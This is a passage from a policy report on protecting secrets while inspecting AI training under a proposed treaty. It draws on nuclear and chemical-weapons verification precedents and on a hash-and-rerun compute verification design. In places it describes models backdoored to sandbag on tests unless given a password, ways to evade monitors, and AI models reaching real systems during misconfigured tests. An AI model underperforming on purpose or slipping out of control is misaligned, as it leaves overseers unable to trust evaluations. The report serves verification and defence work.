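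Inspectors would have to search the data or take samples, and running the searches on the developer's own computers could protect secrets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes controlled querying of datasets among the fullest forms of disclosure it describes. An inspector might ask for every passage that another AI model had written, and see only the matches. The access log would show if an inspector kept searching for a particular bank's customers. The developer would also learn from the log what the inspectors suspected, and a dishonest developer could use this to prepare.

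Even well-supervised access to training data could help a rival. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, rates such access as a high risk for "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about how a developer made a model to build a similar one. An inspector could remember the proportions of code, textbooks and conversations in the data without copying any files.

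### The approved list and the inspectors' workload

The November draft's list of approved techniques would reduce what an inspector could learn from the code. Developers would have to know what was on the list to comply with it, so an inspector should find few unfamiliar methods in an honest developer's program. The inspector could still learn how the developer had combined the methods and made them run efficiently.

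The larger disclosure would come when the treaty body drew up the list, because a company would have to reveal a secret technique to get approval to keep using it. The United States and China can veto changes to the list, so their officials would presumably see the technique too. If the treaty body then rejected the technique for making AI too capable, both governments would already have seen the kind of advance that the treaty is meant to prevent.

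The approval requirement also gives inspectors leverage over the developer. The treaty body may request any additional documentation, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors may withhold approval or require changes. An official who wanted to learn a foreign company's methods could keep asking questions while the company waited to start. Under the book draft, the company's state could appeal an excessive delay, but the November draft has no deadline and no appeal. A treaty could list the questions inspectors may ask and require a written reason for any refusal.

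The number of runs may make such close review impractical. Since 16 H100 chips reach the reporting threshold in about a week, a company with 1,600 chips could complete about 5,000 reportable runs a year, each of which would need American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The book draft's definition of a training run includes later adjustments to a model and large searches for the best settings, so developers would routinely start many runs. By comparison, Hurel and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years.

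Both drafts allow the treaty body to presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It would probably have to extend this presumption to standard training programs. An inspector could then check that a company was using a program the treaty body already knew, which would take less time and expose less.

### Why a copy of the weights is a special case

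Code and data show how to make a model, but anyone who copies the weights has the finished model. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about 27 minutes.

Many models under the treaty would be smaller, because the limit of 10^24 operations makes it hard to train a very large one well. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which the same link could copy in under three minutes. Even an inspection team with staff in the building could miss a transfer that short.

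*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends limiting the bandwidth available to outside evaluators to make large-scale theft harder to commit and easier to detect. On a link of 10 megabits a second, copying 2 terabytes would take more than 18 days. The same link could carry about 400 pages of text a second, more than enough for inspectors who only need to question a model and read its answers. Limiting bandwidth would not stop someone from physically removing a drive.

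Once model weights leak, a company cannot recall the copies, or change them as it would a stolen password. Hurel and colleagues describe how Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Approving the recipients, much as a state would approve inspectors, did not keep the model private.

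A treaty would do little to limit the use of a leaked model. If the recipient stored each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality, a model with one trillion weights would take up 500 gigabytes. It would then fit in the memory of eight H100 chips, half the number that a state may leave undeclared. The recipient could also retrain the model with up to 10^22 operations without reporting it. Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using existing models that developers have published, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them.

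The harm from a leak depends on whether the training run was permitted. The drafters set the limit of 10^24 operations below the level at which they expect AI trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous. A leaked checkpoint from a permitted run would therefore mainly hurt its owner, although it would also give a violator a head start on a more capable model. But handing over a model from a prohibited run as evidence would create a second copy of something the treaty forbids. A state that discovers such a run must halt it, but Article IV(2) does not specify what happens to the weights. Sealing them where they are, under joint guard, would be safer than sending them to the treaty body.

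### Does the ban on removing data fit the checkpoint clause?

In the November draft, Article IV(2)(c) forbids inspectors to remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility. The next clause, (d), requires the state to provide checkpoints to the treaty body on request, including the final trained model. The ban may therefore protect all the facility's data except the checkpoints, which are the most valuable and most need protection.

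The clauses do not flatly contradict each other, and negotiators could reconcile them in at least four ways:

- **The state delivers the checkpoint.** Clause (c) restricts inspectors, while (d) places a duty on the state. An inspector may not carry a checkpoint out, but the state must send one through an official channel. This stays closest to the wording, and it would give the state a record of every copy.
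- **The ban covers only American and Chinese inspectors.** Clause (c) follows directly after a clause about these inspectors, whereas (d) concerns the treaty body, which has its own staff. The treaty body's staff could then take a checkpoint away. The ban would achieve little if the two governments could obtain the checkpoint from the treaty body, which has to share information about declared runs with them.
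- **The checkpoint clause is an exception.** Lawyers often treat a specific rule as an exception to a general one. Inspectors could then carry out a checkpoint that the treaty body had requested, but nothing else. However, (d) does not limit how often the body may ask or for what reason, so it could request every checkpoint of every run.
- **The state provides the checkpoint on site.** The treaty body's staff could test the model at the training facility, and no copy would leave. Charnock and colleagues use the term in a similar way. They list checkpoints among the things that an evaluator can question without seeing inside the model, and the developer does not have to hand over the weights.

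Clause (d) is most naturally read as requiring the state to deliver the checkpoints. Clause (a) expressly allows review of code and data at the facility, and (d) has no similar wording, which suggests that the drafters expected checkpoints to leave the facility. But on-site testing serves the purpose of the ban better. Scher and colleagues want to evaluate these models to track AI progress and adjust the limits on training. The treaty body would have to run the models to do this, but it would not need its own copies. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an annex, which could state that checkpoints remain at the facility.

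The book draft does not ban removal, so this conflict does not arise there. But both drafts have a related problem with training data. A model can memorise parts of its training text, and Hurel and colleagues cite research in which outsiders recovered some of the training data of GPT-2, an early language model. If the agency receives a checkpoint, it may also receive passages from medical or bank records that its staff were allowed to see only under supervision.

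Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation because it gives full control over access to the weights and training data. They considered it infeasible in 2025, partly because no international AI authority existed and partly because states would fear espionage and resent the intrusion. An AI treaty would create such an authority but could not remove the fear of espionage.

Testing at the developer's facility also makes cheating easier. A developer could substitute a weaker model for the one it had trained, so inspectors would need to confirm the model's identity, for example with a digital fingerprint of its weights. The developer could also record the test questions and train its next model to answer them harmlessly. Inspectors would have to change their questions often, and might need to run the tests on isolated machines that both sides had checked.

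Moving the model to the treaty body's own laboratory would keep the inspectors' test questions secret, but the laboratory would hold models from many rival developers and so attract the most capable spies. It would also have to stop the models from reaching real computer systems, as some AI models did during misconfigured outside tests in 2026.

### What inspectors can learn without a copy

Evaluators grade access by how much of a model they can examine. With black-box access, the lowest level, they can only ask the model questions and read its answers. With grey-box access they can also examine some of its internals, and with white-box access they can examine all of them. Tlaie and Farrell add a grade they call "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any test on the internals but cannot copy the weights.

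| Access | What inspectors can do | What they can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Question the model, its earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training | Obvious dangerous abilities | Answers that a rival could use to train an imitation |
| Grey-box | See how likely the model thinks each next word is, view some internal signals, and retrain the model on chosen examples | More exact estimates of ability, including some hidden abilities | Parts of the design, such as the size of the model's layers |
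| De facto white-box | Run any test on the internals while the weights stay on the owner's computers | Hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance, with more confidence | Much of the design, and possibly some weights |
| Copy of the weights | Run all of these tests anywhere and at any time | The same | The whole model, permanently |

Black-box testing works best when the model's owner is honest. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can try only a tiny share of possible questions, and that the method has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a secret trigger. A state could train a model to fail tests on cyberattacks unless the question contained a password. Inspectors without the password would conclude that the model was harmless.

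Grey-box access gives inspectors a better chance of detecting deliberate underperformance on tests. They could briefly retrain the model on a few correct answers and see whether its performance suddenly improved. They would also need fewer questions to measure ordinary abilities, because the probabilities behind each answer contain more information than the answer alone. But those probabilities can also help an outsider work out the model's size and design.

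With de facto white-box access, inspectors could examine a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while working on an answer, for signs that it was concealing an ability. Charnock and colleagues expect this access to permit the most accurate evaluations, but the evidence comes from models whose weights are public. In January 2026 they reported that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a model whose owner keeps the weights private. Negotiators therefore cannot yet tell how well it would work against a government that was trying to deceive inspectors.

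None of these tests requires inspectors to take the weights away. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work through a restricted interface or at the developer's site, so that the weights stay on its servers. Hurel and colleagues, however, define white-box access to include reading the weights. A treaty that granted inspectors only "white-box access" could mean either a supervised examination or a complete copy, so it should state whether the weights may leave the developer's servers.

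Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, because someone could copy the weights directly. Questioning the model carries a medium risk, because a rival can train its own model on many of the answers, a method known as distillation. They cite a 2025 statement by OpenAI that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used automated questioning to distill OpenAI's models. A limit of a few thousand questions per inspection would make distillation much less useful, but would leave more of the model untested.

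They find that permission to change a model carries the greatest overall risk, because someone could insert a backdoor or remove the model's safety controls. That risk matters less in a treaty inspection, because inspectors could retrain a temporary copy on an isolated machine at the site and the developer could watch them delete it afterwards.

The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative, come from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The project, which Google supported, covered access by evaluation companies and independent researchers but excluded access by government regulators. It lists state-sponsored groups among the main threats to model weights. Under the November draft, some of the people examining the model would be officials of a rival state, so the risk of theft could be higher than rated.

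Some of the recommended protections would also be harder to use in a treaty inspection. Hurel and colleagues propose environments from which nobody can export data and accounts that expire automatically, and would have the developer run these controls. That is reasonable when a company invites evaluators to test its product, but an inspected developer may be the suspect and could use its control of the system to hide evidence. The treaty body would need to check the equipment or run it jointly with the developer.

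Inspectors also need different access for different questions:

- To check that a run used only approved techniques, they need the code and some assurance that the developer ran that code. They do not need the weights.
- To check that a run stayed below 10^24 operations, they need records of chip use. Rerunning part of the training could confirm the records, which may require temporary access to checkpoints.
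- To find out whether the finished model has dangerous abilities, they need to test it. They could begin with black-box tests, and examine the internals if the results were suspicious or the model was unusually capable.

This would replace the drafts' open-ended right to checkpoints with a right that expands as the questions become more serious. Most developers would then never have to show inspectors their models' internals. The treaty body would have to justify each increase in access, and a developer could object if the justification was weak.

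### Access that companies already give

Companies already let outsiders test their models, but they give much less access than Article IV would require. Charnock and colleagues found that the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. No leading company appeared to have told evaluators more than general facts about its training data, such as which topics it had excluded. OpenAI assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This evidence comes from public information, so companies may have given more access in private.

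OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and their known weaknesses. This shows that companies will reveal sensitive material to a government they trust, but it is weaker evidence that an American company would reveal the same material to Chinese officials.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act of 2024. Companies that sign the code commit to giving independent evaluators "appropriate" access to their most powerful models. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the code does not define how deep the access should be. Charnock and colleagues interpret the minimum as black-box testing before release, including tests of checkpoints and of versions with the fewest safety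 measures. They consider grey-box access the current state of the art.

Article 92 of the Act also lets the European Commission itself evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents are insufficient or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts. Article 78 requires the authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need to assess the risk.

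Article IV of the AI drafts has no test of necessity like the one in Article 78. It requires all the code and access to all the data, and relies on supervision to limit the damage. Such a test would require the treaty body to explain why it needed a particular dataset or checkpoint. Some inspectors would probably still ask for everything, arguing that they could not know in advance where a violation was hidden.

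The European rules also operate in easier conditions. The Commission does not represent a rival military power, and a company can challenge its decisions in court. The Act excludes AI that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whereas Article IV covers training by governments as well as companies. The EU's experience could therefore help negotiators write rules for commercial developers, but it offers little guidance on inspecting a defence ministry's model.

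Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September 2026 by committing to accept embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could study a company's work for longer than the few days that outside testers have often received, and could notice a change in a training run that they would miss on a single visit.

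How useful these arrangements are as a model for a treaty depends on their terms. If the evaluators could examine the internals of closed models on the companies' own computers, they would carry out the trial that Charnock and colleagues found missing. They could show how much testing is possible without removing the weights, and how often companies refuse requests on grounds of secrecy. But the companies volunteered for this scrutiny, so the absence of leaks would only partly reassure a company that had to admit inspectors from a rival state.

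## Checks that report only an agreed answer

The inspections described so far let a person look at a developer's code, data or model, and then restrict what that person may do with the knowledge. A machine could instead examine the secret material and show the inspector only a type of result that both sides had agreed on in advance, such as yes or no. Arms-control researchers call such equipment an information barrier. The inspected state has to be sure that the equipment reveals nothing else, and the inspecting state has to be sure that the result is true. Governments found it hard to meet both conditions even for missiles and warheads.

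### The gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. The Soviet Union could still make the larger SS-25 at its factory in Votkinsk, but one stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20 from the outside. American inspectors at the factory gate had to tell the two apart without going inside.

Every vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through one gate. The inspectors weighed and measured it, and let it go if it was too small or too light. If the Soviet side declared that a large vehicle held no missile, the inspectors could look inside. If the vehicle did hold a missile, they measured the outside of the canister and X-rayed the railcar with a machine called CargoScan, which gave the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened.

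These checks revealed the size of the stages but very little about how the factory built them. The inspectors' monthly reports also counted the missiles that left, so Washington learned how many legal missiles Votkinsk was producing, a number the treaty did not restrict.

Soviet officials had to approve CargoScan's technical documents and operating procedures before anyone used it. The treaty also let each side examine equipment the other brought into the country and hold back anything unrelated to the inspection. But an X-ray image can contain far more than two measurements. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets worried about how the machine might affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details it might reveal.

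In March 1990 the Americans considered CargoScan ready but the Soviet side did not, so a railcar carrying a missile waited under joint guard for more than a week. The Soviet side then opened the canister at the Americans' request. The inspectors shone torches inside and saw three stages, which pointed to an SS-25 because the SS-20 had two. The railcar left without a scan. The Americans called the incident an ambiguity, not a violation. Officials from both countries met at the site, and scanning then began before the end of the month.

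Opening the canister settled the immediate question while the two governments argued about the machine. An AI treaty would need a similar fallback in case one side stopped trusting the equipment, but it would be harder to find one because looking into a canister reveals much less than looking at a training program.

### Red and green lights for warheads

Radiation from the plutonium in a warhead reveals its exact composition, which nuclear powers keep secret. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* explains that any useful measurement of a classified object is classified, but the outcome of comparing it with an unclassified threshold is not. An information barrier therefore makes the measurement inside a closed system and shows a green light if the result fits the host's declaration or a red light if it does not.

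On 16 August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory used a machine that reported only agreed answers to check the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon while Russian officials watched. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes the test, which released no classified information. Greg White's *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (2012) lists the six results that the machine produced in about an hour: whether the object contained plutonium, and whether that plutonium was weapons-grade, exceeded 500 grams, was older than a set date, was free of oxide, and was roughly symmetrical.

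The Russian officials received six yes-or-no answers, or six bits of information. The 500-gram threshold revealed nothing classified, because it was already public that every American plutonium core contains at least that much.

White distinguishes between certification, in which the host checks that the machine cannot release secrets, and authentication, in which the visitors check that its results are true. To satisfy the host, the designers kept the measurements in memory that was erased when the power went off, and added a switch that cut the power if anyone opened the enclosure. To satisfy the visitors, the scientists first measured two unclassified samples of plutonium in full view. After the secret measurement, the Russian delegation chose one of the samples for a repeat measurement in secret mode. This test would have detected a machine that always showed green in secret mode, but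 it might have missed one that could tell a weapon from a sample.

The United States certified the machine for its own laboratory and documented it as if Russia were going to authenticate it. Russia later built a similar system, which it certified for a Russian facility and demonstrated in the closed city of Sarov in 2009. These were demonstrations, so neither system had to convince a government that suspected the other side of cheating.

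Simple machines are easier for both sides to check. Between 2005 and 2008, an American team built a version from commercial parts, including a Windows computer, on the theory that nobody can easily tamper with parts that inspectors pick at random from ordinary suppliers. White concludes that this made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate. Commercial products have many unnecessary functions, and their makers rarely publish the full design. The computers that would check an AI model are far more complicated than a radiation counter.

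Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway tried to create trust by designing a barrier together. Hoibraten (2011) describes two prototypes, one built in each country to the same design, and their use in a June 2009 exercise in Norway, where radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported on the exercise to other governments. By 2012 the device could measure real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The team wrote two versions of its software, one in a high-level programming language and one in a low-level language, to find out which was easier to authenticate.

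This device reports only whether plutonium is weapons-grade. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, still called it a research tool after eight years of work and predicted difficulties in using it outside the laboratory. The device cannot determine where an object came from, so a host could present plutonium that had never been in a warhead. Inspectors would need seals and continuous surveillance to rule that out.

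### One AI job, from the record to the verdict

Naci Cankaya applies the same idea to data centres in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya is on the MIRI team that published the November draft. He assumes the worst case for a treaty, in which the operator and the verifier (the side checking the operator) are hostile governments with the best hackers in the world, and neither would trust a chip the other had made.

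The system relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits that a program computes from data of any length. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from its hash, although someone who already had a copy could identify the data by hashing the copy and comparing the results. Hashes also provide tamper evidence. If an operator hands over a hash today and edits the file tomorrow, the file will no longer match the hash.

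Take the data centre described earlier, where a bank uses an AI model to detect fraud. One of the bank's requests would go through these steps:

1. The bank sends a transaction and the model returns an answer. On the way, an optical splitter copies the signal to a recording device called a network tap. The splitter is only fused glass fibre with no electronics, so both sides can inspect it.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic, without sorting or interpreting it, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, and would notice if the tap sent anything else.
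3. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a declaration of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching traffic, the model and the technical settings to a sealed room inside the data centre.
5. The room contains at least three small groups of computers. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each group checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the job and tests whether the treaty allows it.
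6. If all three agree, a signed result leaves the room, and both sides receive it. The digital signature shows which device produced the result and that nobody has altered it.

The operator does not know which jobs the verifier will choose, so it has to declare all of them correctly. If the job was lawful, the result only needs to contain the hashes the verifier asked about, and the data the job processed, such as a bank's transaction, stays in the building.

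If the operator cannot produce matching data, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer from the original, the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty, and the two sides have to investigate. If the three groups of computers disagree, nothing leaves the room until someone finds out why.

People would still have to guard the equipment. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and every device they touch, along with random inspections of the optical parts. The inspectors would be in the building but would have no reason to read anything on its computers.

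### How many jobs the verifier must check

If a share *f* of the workloads is false and a rerun always exposes a false one, a single random check misses with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* checks catch at least one false workload is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1 per cent are false, 300 checks have a 95.1 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent.

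The total number of workloads does not appear in the formula. Cankaya concludes that the cost of reaching a given level of confidence does not grow with the amount of computing under observation. That is true for a fixed share, but the AI drafts limit the size of a training run, and the same run takes up a smaller share of a larger site. Using the figure from Scher and colleagues that 10^24 operations take one H100 chip about 11,700 days, the number of checks does grow:

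| H100 chips at the site | Share of a month's computing in one prohibited run | Checks for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 2.4% | 122 |
| 100,000 | 0.39% | 767 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.039% | 7,680 |

These numbers are still manageable, but they depend on how the verifier counts. If a week of training counted as one workload among a million customer requests, random checks would almost never find it, so the verifier has to sample equal portions of chip time.

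A rerun may also miss some violations. If it detected a false workload only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one when 1 per cent of workloads were false. The verifier would need about 600 checks to get back to 95 per cent.

If each check produces one yes or no answer, 300 checks release 300 bits. A model with 13 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, contains 208 billion bits. Even if every answer revealed one bit of the model, a verifier running 300 checks a day would need about 1.9 million years to copy it.

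Limiting the number of answers gives less protection to short secrets. Many encryption keys are 256 bits long, so a day's answers could reveal one. A single bit could reveal whether a certain army is a customer. The treaty would therefore have to specify the questions as well as the number of answers. Cankaya's design would let the two sides load new checking programs at any time, and he suggests hardware that runs a program only if both have signed it. Without that rule, the verifier could ask one yes-or-no question after another about a rival's training methods.

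### Where the system could fail

The hashes are useful only if the taps record everything that matters. For inference, Cankaya would put the taps on the links that carry customers' questions and the model's answers. Training mostly sends data between chips inside the cluster, where these taps would miss it. To monitor training, he would either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the internal networks, which are so fast that the taps would probably have to record random samples. The AI drafts mainly cover training, so they depend on the harder version of the system.

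Rerunning training is also slow. In a sealed room, 32 chips would take at least 50 minutes to repeat one minute of work by 1,600 similar chips.

An operator might also declare some chips idle and train on them without sending anything out. One defence is to fill the supposedly empty memory with random data and then ask for parts of it at unpredictable moments. A machine hiding a model in that memory could not answer quickly enough. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a group of servers and hours for its disks, and the servers could not serve customers in the meantime.

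Results could leave a data centre by radio, by sound or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders could keep such channels below a few thousand bits a second but could not eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, an operator would need more than six years to move out a model with 13 billion weights. The same channel could carry about 125 characters of text a second, enough for someone outside to use a hidden model.

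A rerun may not match the original exactly, because AI chips split up their sums in different ways. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. If the treaty accepted near matches, an operator could hide information in the small differences. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the work and how many requests the chips processed together, so that the checking computers can imitate the original order of the sums.

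If one honest check in 1,000 failed because of a technical fault, 300 checks a day would produce about 110 false alarms a year at a single site. The AI drafts allow only 20 challenge inspections a year in a whole country, so the parties could not send inspectors after every alarm. But if they became used to ignoring alarms, a violator could blame a fault when caught. A dishonest verifier could also trigger faults on purpose, and each one would leak one bit of information. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors, set a limit on faults and agree in advance how to investigate them, but he does not specify the investigation procedure.

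Deciding who builds the equipment is harder for AI than it was for Britain and Norway, which could design a simple device together. Cankaya considers a jointly trusted AI chip close to impossible, because researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip during manufacture with almost no visible change. He therefore proposes that each side bring its own computers, whose results must agree. For the heavy calculation, a side could use fast commercial chips that it does not trust, controlled by a much simpler computer that it does trust. The fast chips would not receive the operator's claimed result, so a sabotaged chip could not produce a matching result without doing the calculation.

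This arrangement would place the verifier's machines in a room with the operator's model weights. Cankaya accepts almost no leakage from that room. Under the November draft, the risk of a leak would at least be mutual for the United States and China, but not for other countries.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the sealed room. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, and the operator can produce it on its own computers. Cankaya cites a test in which a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of about 2,000 tokens through a 13-billion-weight model. At that speed, three chips could produce about 300 proofs a day. Larger models would need more chips. Current methods usually require the operator to publish the model's basic design. They also use whole numbers and cannot yet efficiently reproduce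 how AI chips round numbers.

None of this would reveal a cluster that the state had never declared, because even a perfect record of 500 declared racks would not tell inspectors whether there were more racks in another building.

### What engineers have tested

The estimate by Harack and colleagues of about five more years of work dates from 2025. Cankaya is aiming for a system that technicians could install within weeks or months, at less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Those are design goals, and he has no complete prototype to test them on. He calls the paper a working draft of "my current best idea" and asks specialists to correct it. Engineers have tested some of the parts:

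| Part | Result that Cankaya reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and defence agencies already use ordinary ones; the engineering firm Amodo Design is studying taps for AI networks | A hashing tap that two hostile states could both accept; proof that optical splitting works at the speed of the internal networks |
| Filter for hidden signals in traffic | Researchers at Rice University built one on a programmable switch | A version with its rules fixed in the hardware |
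| Exact reruns | Cankaya reproduced the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small public model | An efficient program, and tests on large models |
| Memory checks | Amodo Design ran first experiments on wiping memory | Proof that a check over the network can tell one server's memory from another's |
| Automated judgement | Hausenloy and Li had the AI model Claude tell training from inference using readings from the hardware | Resistance to an operator who is trying to deceive it |

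The exact reruns are perhaps the most encouraging result, because mismatches between honestly run computers would make every verdict unreliable. But the system's own designer ran the test, on a model with about four billion weights, so it is much weaker evidence than a trial against a hostile government would be. The hardest tasks are probably combining the parts and having skilled attackers try to defeat them.

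The nuclear record is also a reason for caution about timing. Britain and Norway were friendly and their device had only one function, yet after eight years they were still not ready to use it. AI engineers may move faster because they have more money and can buy many of their components, but they are attempting something much more complicated.

### Power meters and network limits

Simpler checks could start sooner and would expose less information. A power meter shows how hard the chips are working but reveals nothing about the customers or the model. Hausenloy and Li's demonstration suggests that power readings may reveal more when inspectors combine them with temperature, memory use and chip speed. An operator could try to disguise training by adding pointless calculations until the readings looked like those from ordinary customer traffic.

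Limiting the speed of the connections between chips makes large-scale training harder without monitoring it. Inspectors can check the cables while learning almost nothing about the work done on the chips, but they cannot show that no training took place. Such limits are less effective against newer training methods, in which groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally.

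Cankaya considers coarse measurements such as total operations insufficient, partly because he wants to enforce detailed rules, including bans on particular uses of AI. The draft AI treaties require less detailed measurements because their central limit is itself a total. If the power meter of a cluster of 100 H100 chips showed only 30 days of activity, the cluster could not have completed a prohibited run of 117 days on its own, and inspectors would not have to examine any jobs. They would still need to ask whether the operator had started the run elsewhere and brought in a checkpoint.

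A meter is much less useful at a large site. The data centre with 16,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in about 18 hours, and its meter would show heavy use all month because it had customers. To find out which jobs the chips had done, the treaty body would need either reruns or inspectors who could read the records.

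## Confidentiality after the inspection: storage, sharing and leaks

Whatever inspectors read at a site goes into notes, reports and the treaty body's computers, where the company can no longer cover it or lock it away.

Suppose a French company reports a lawful training run, and an inspector notices an unusual method of preparing the training data. The method breaks no rule, but competitors would want it. The company's protection now depends on who else may learn of the method, what they may do with it, and what happens if it leaks.

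### The IAEA's rules

Under paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model text for the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and may not pass on anything it learns from safeguards to any state, organisation or person. It may still give specific information to its Board of Governors, and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as the agency's task requires. It may also publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

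The ban covers all information from inspections, whether or not it is marked secret. Under such a rule, the inspector at the French company would not have to decide whether the method was a trade secret before keeping quiet about it.

Nuclear inspectors' duty of confidentiality is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Safeguards rules from the 1960s, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, barred International Atomic Energy Agency staff from disclosing secrets to anyone except the Director General and colleagues he had authorised.

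If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, it can keep the drawings on its premises and ask the IAEA to examine them there, as long as they stay available for further examination. This rule is a precedent for on-site review of training code, which the November draft allows but does not require.

Because states declare more under the Additional Protocol, its Article 15 adds to the secrecy rules. The agency must maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure that covers the handling of confidential information, staff conditions of employment, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically, which gives governments control over the standard. Article 15 itself does not set a penalty for leaks or provide for compensation.

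### The OPCW's rules

The CWC has a separate Confidentiality Annex, and the OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) explains how it works in practice. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to harm that state or the convention.

The Director-General has to consider possible damage to companies as well as states, and whether disclosure would give one competitor an advantage. A state may not label information confidential to hide a violation, or to withhold what the convention entitles other states to see.

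The policy defines information very broadly. It includes samples, and anything a person picks up simply by being at a site, so a method that the inspector remembered but never wrote down would count. If these rules applied to the French company, its method would go through the following steps:

1. The inspector may record the method only if it bears on compliance. If the inspector came across it by accident and it is irrelevant, it must stay out of the notes.
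2. Staff at headquarters assess the notes and assign one of three levels, Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, depending on how much damage a leak would do.
3. The OPCW stores the notes securely and, as far as verification allows, in a form that does not directly identify the site. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only for that site can stay there under lock and key.
4. Only staff who need the notes for their work may read them. A written job description sets out each person's access, and France gets 30 days' notice before a new person receives clearance for confidential information about activities on its territory.
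5. The OPCW may release the notes with France's express consent. Otherwise it needs a procedure that limits the release to what the convention requires.
6. Any government that receives them must protect them, and may use them only in connection with its rights and duties under the convention.

Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last through their employment and for five years afterward, and their general duty not to disclose what they learned has no end date. An AI research method may lose most of its commercial value in less than five years.

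The Director-General must promptly investigate if France alleges a leak, or if there are sufficient signs of a breach even without a complaint. He can discipline the person responsible and, if the breach is serious, waive that person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. France must cooperate with the investigation as far as it can.

This leaves the head of the organisation investigating his own staff. The annex therefore provides for a second body, the Confidentiality Commission, to handle disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW. The OPCW describes the Commission as essential to trust in its secrecy rules. Member states elected the Commission's first 20 members for two years, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997).

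### What a company can recover

The French company could obtain very little from either organisation. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. The Commission deals with states, so the company would have to persuade the French government to bring its case. An investigation might end the leaker's career, but the competitor would still have the method.

The standard IAEA agreement is slightly more generous to governments. A state can claim against the agency for damage caused by safeguards, and international law governs the claim. If the two cannot settle, either may take the dispute to arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, those two elect a third, and the tribunal's decision is binding. The company is not a party to the case, and the agreement does not require the state to share any money it wins with it.

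A national law can fill this gap. The 1998 US law implementing the CWC lets a company sue the US government if OPCW inspectors take its property, including proprietary information. The company must first present enough evidence that an inspector took or disclosed the information without permission. The government must then disprove the claim. Among other things, the court considers whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

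Shifting the burden of proof would help AI companies, which could rarely show how a method reached a competitor. A competitor that starts using the method six months after an inspection may have learned it from an inspector, hired one of the company's engineers, or thought of it independently. The drawback is that taxpayers might sometimes compensate a company when no inspector had leaked anything.

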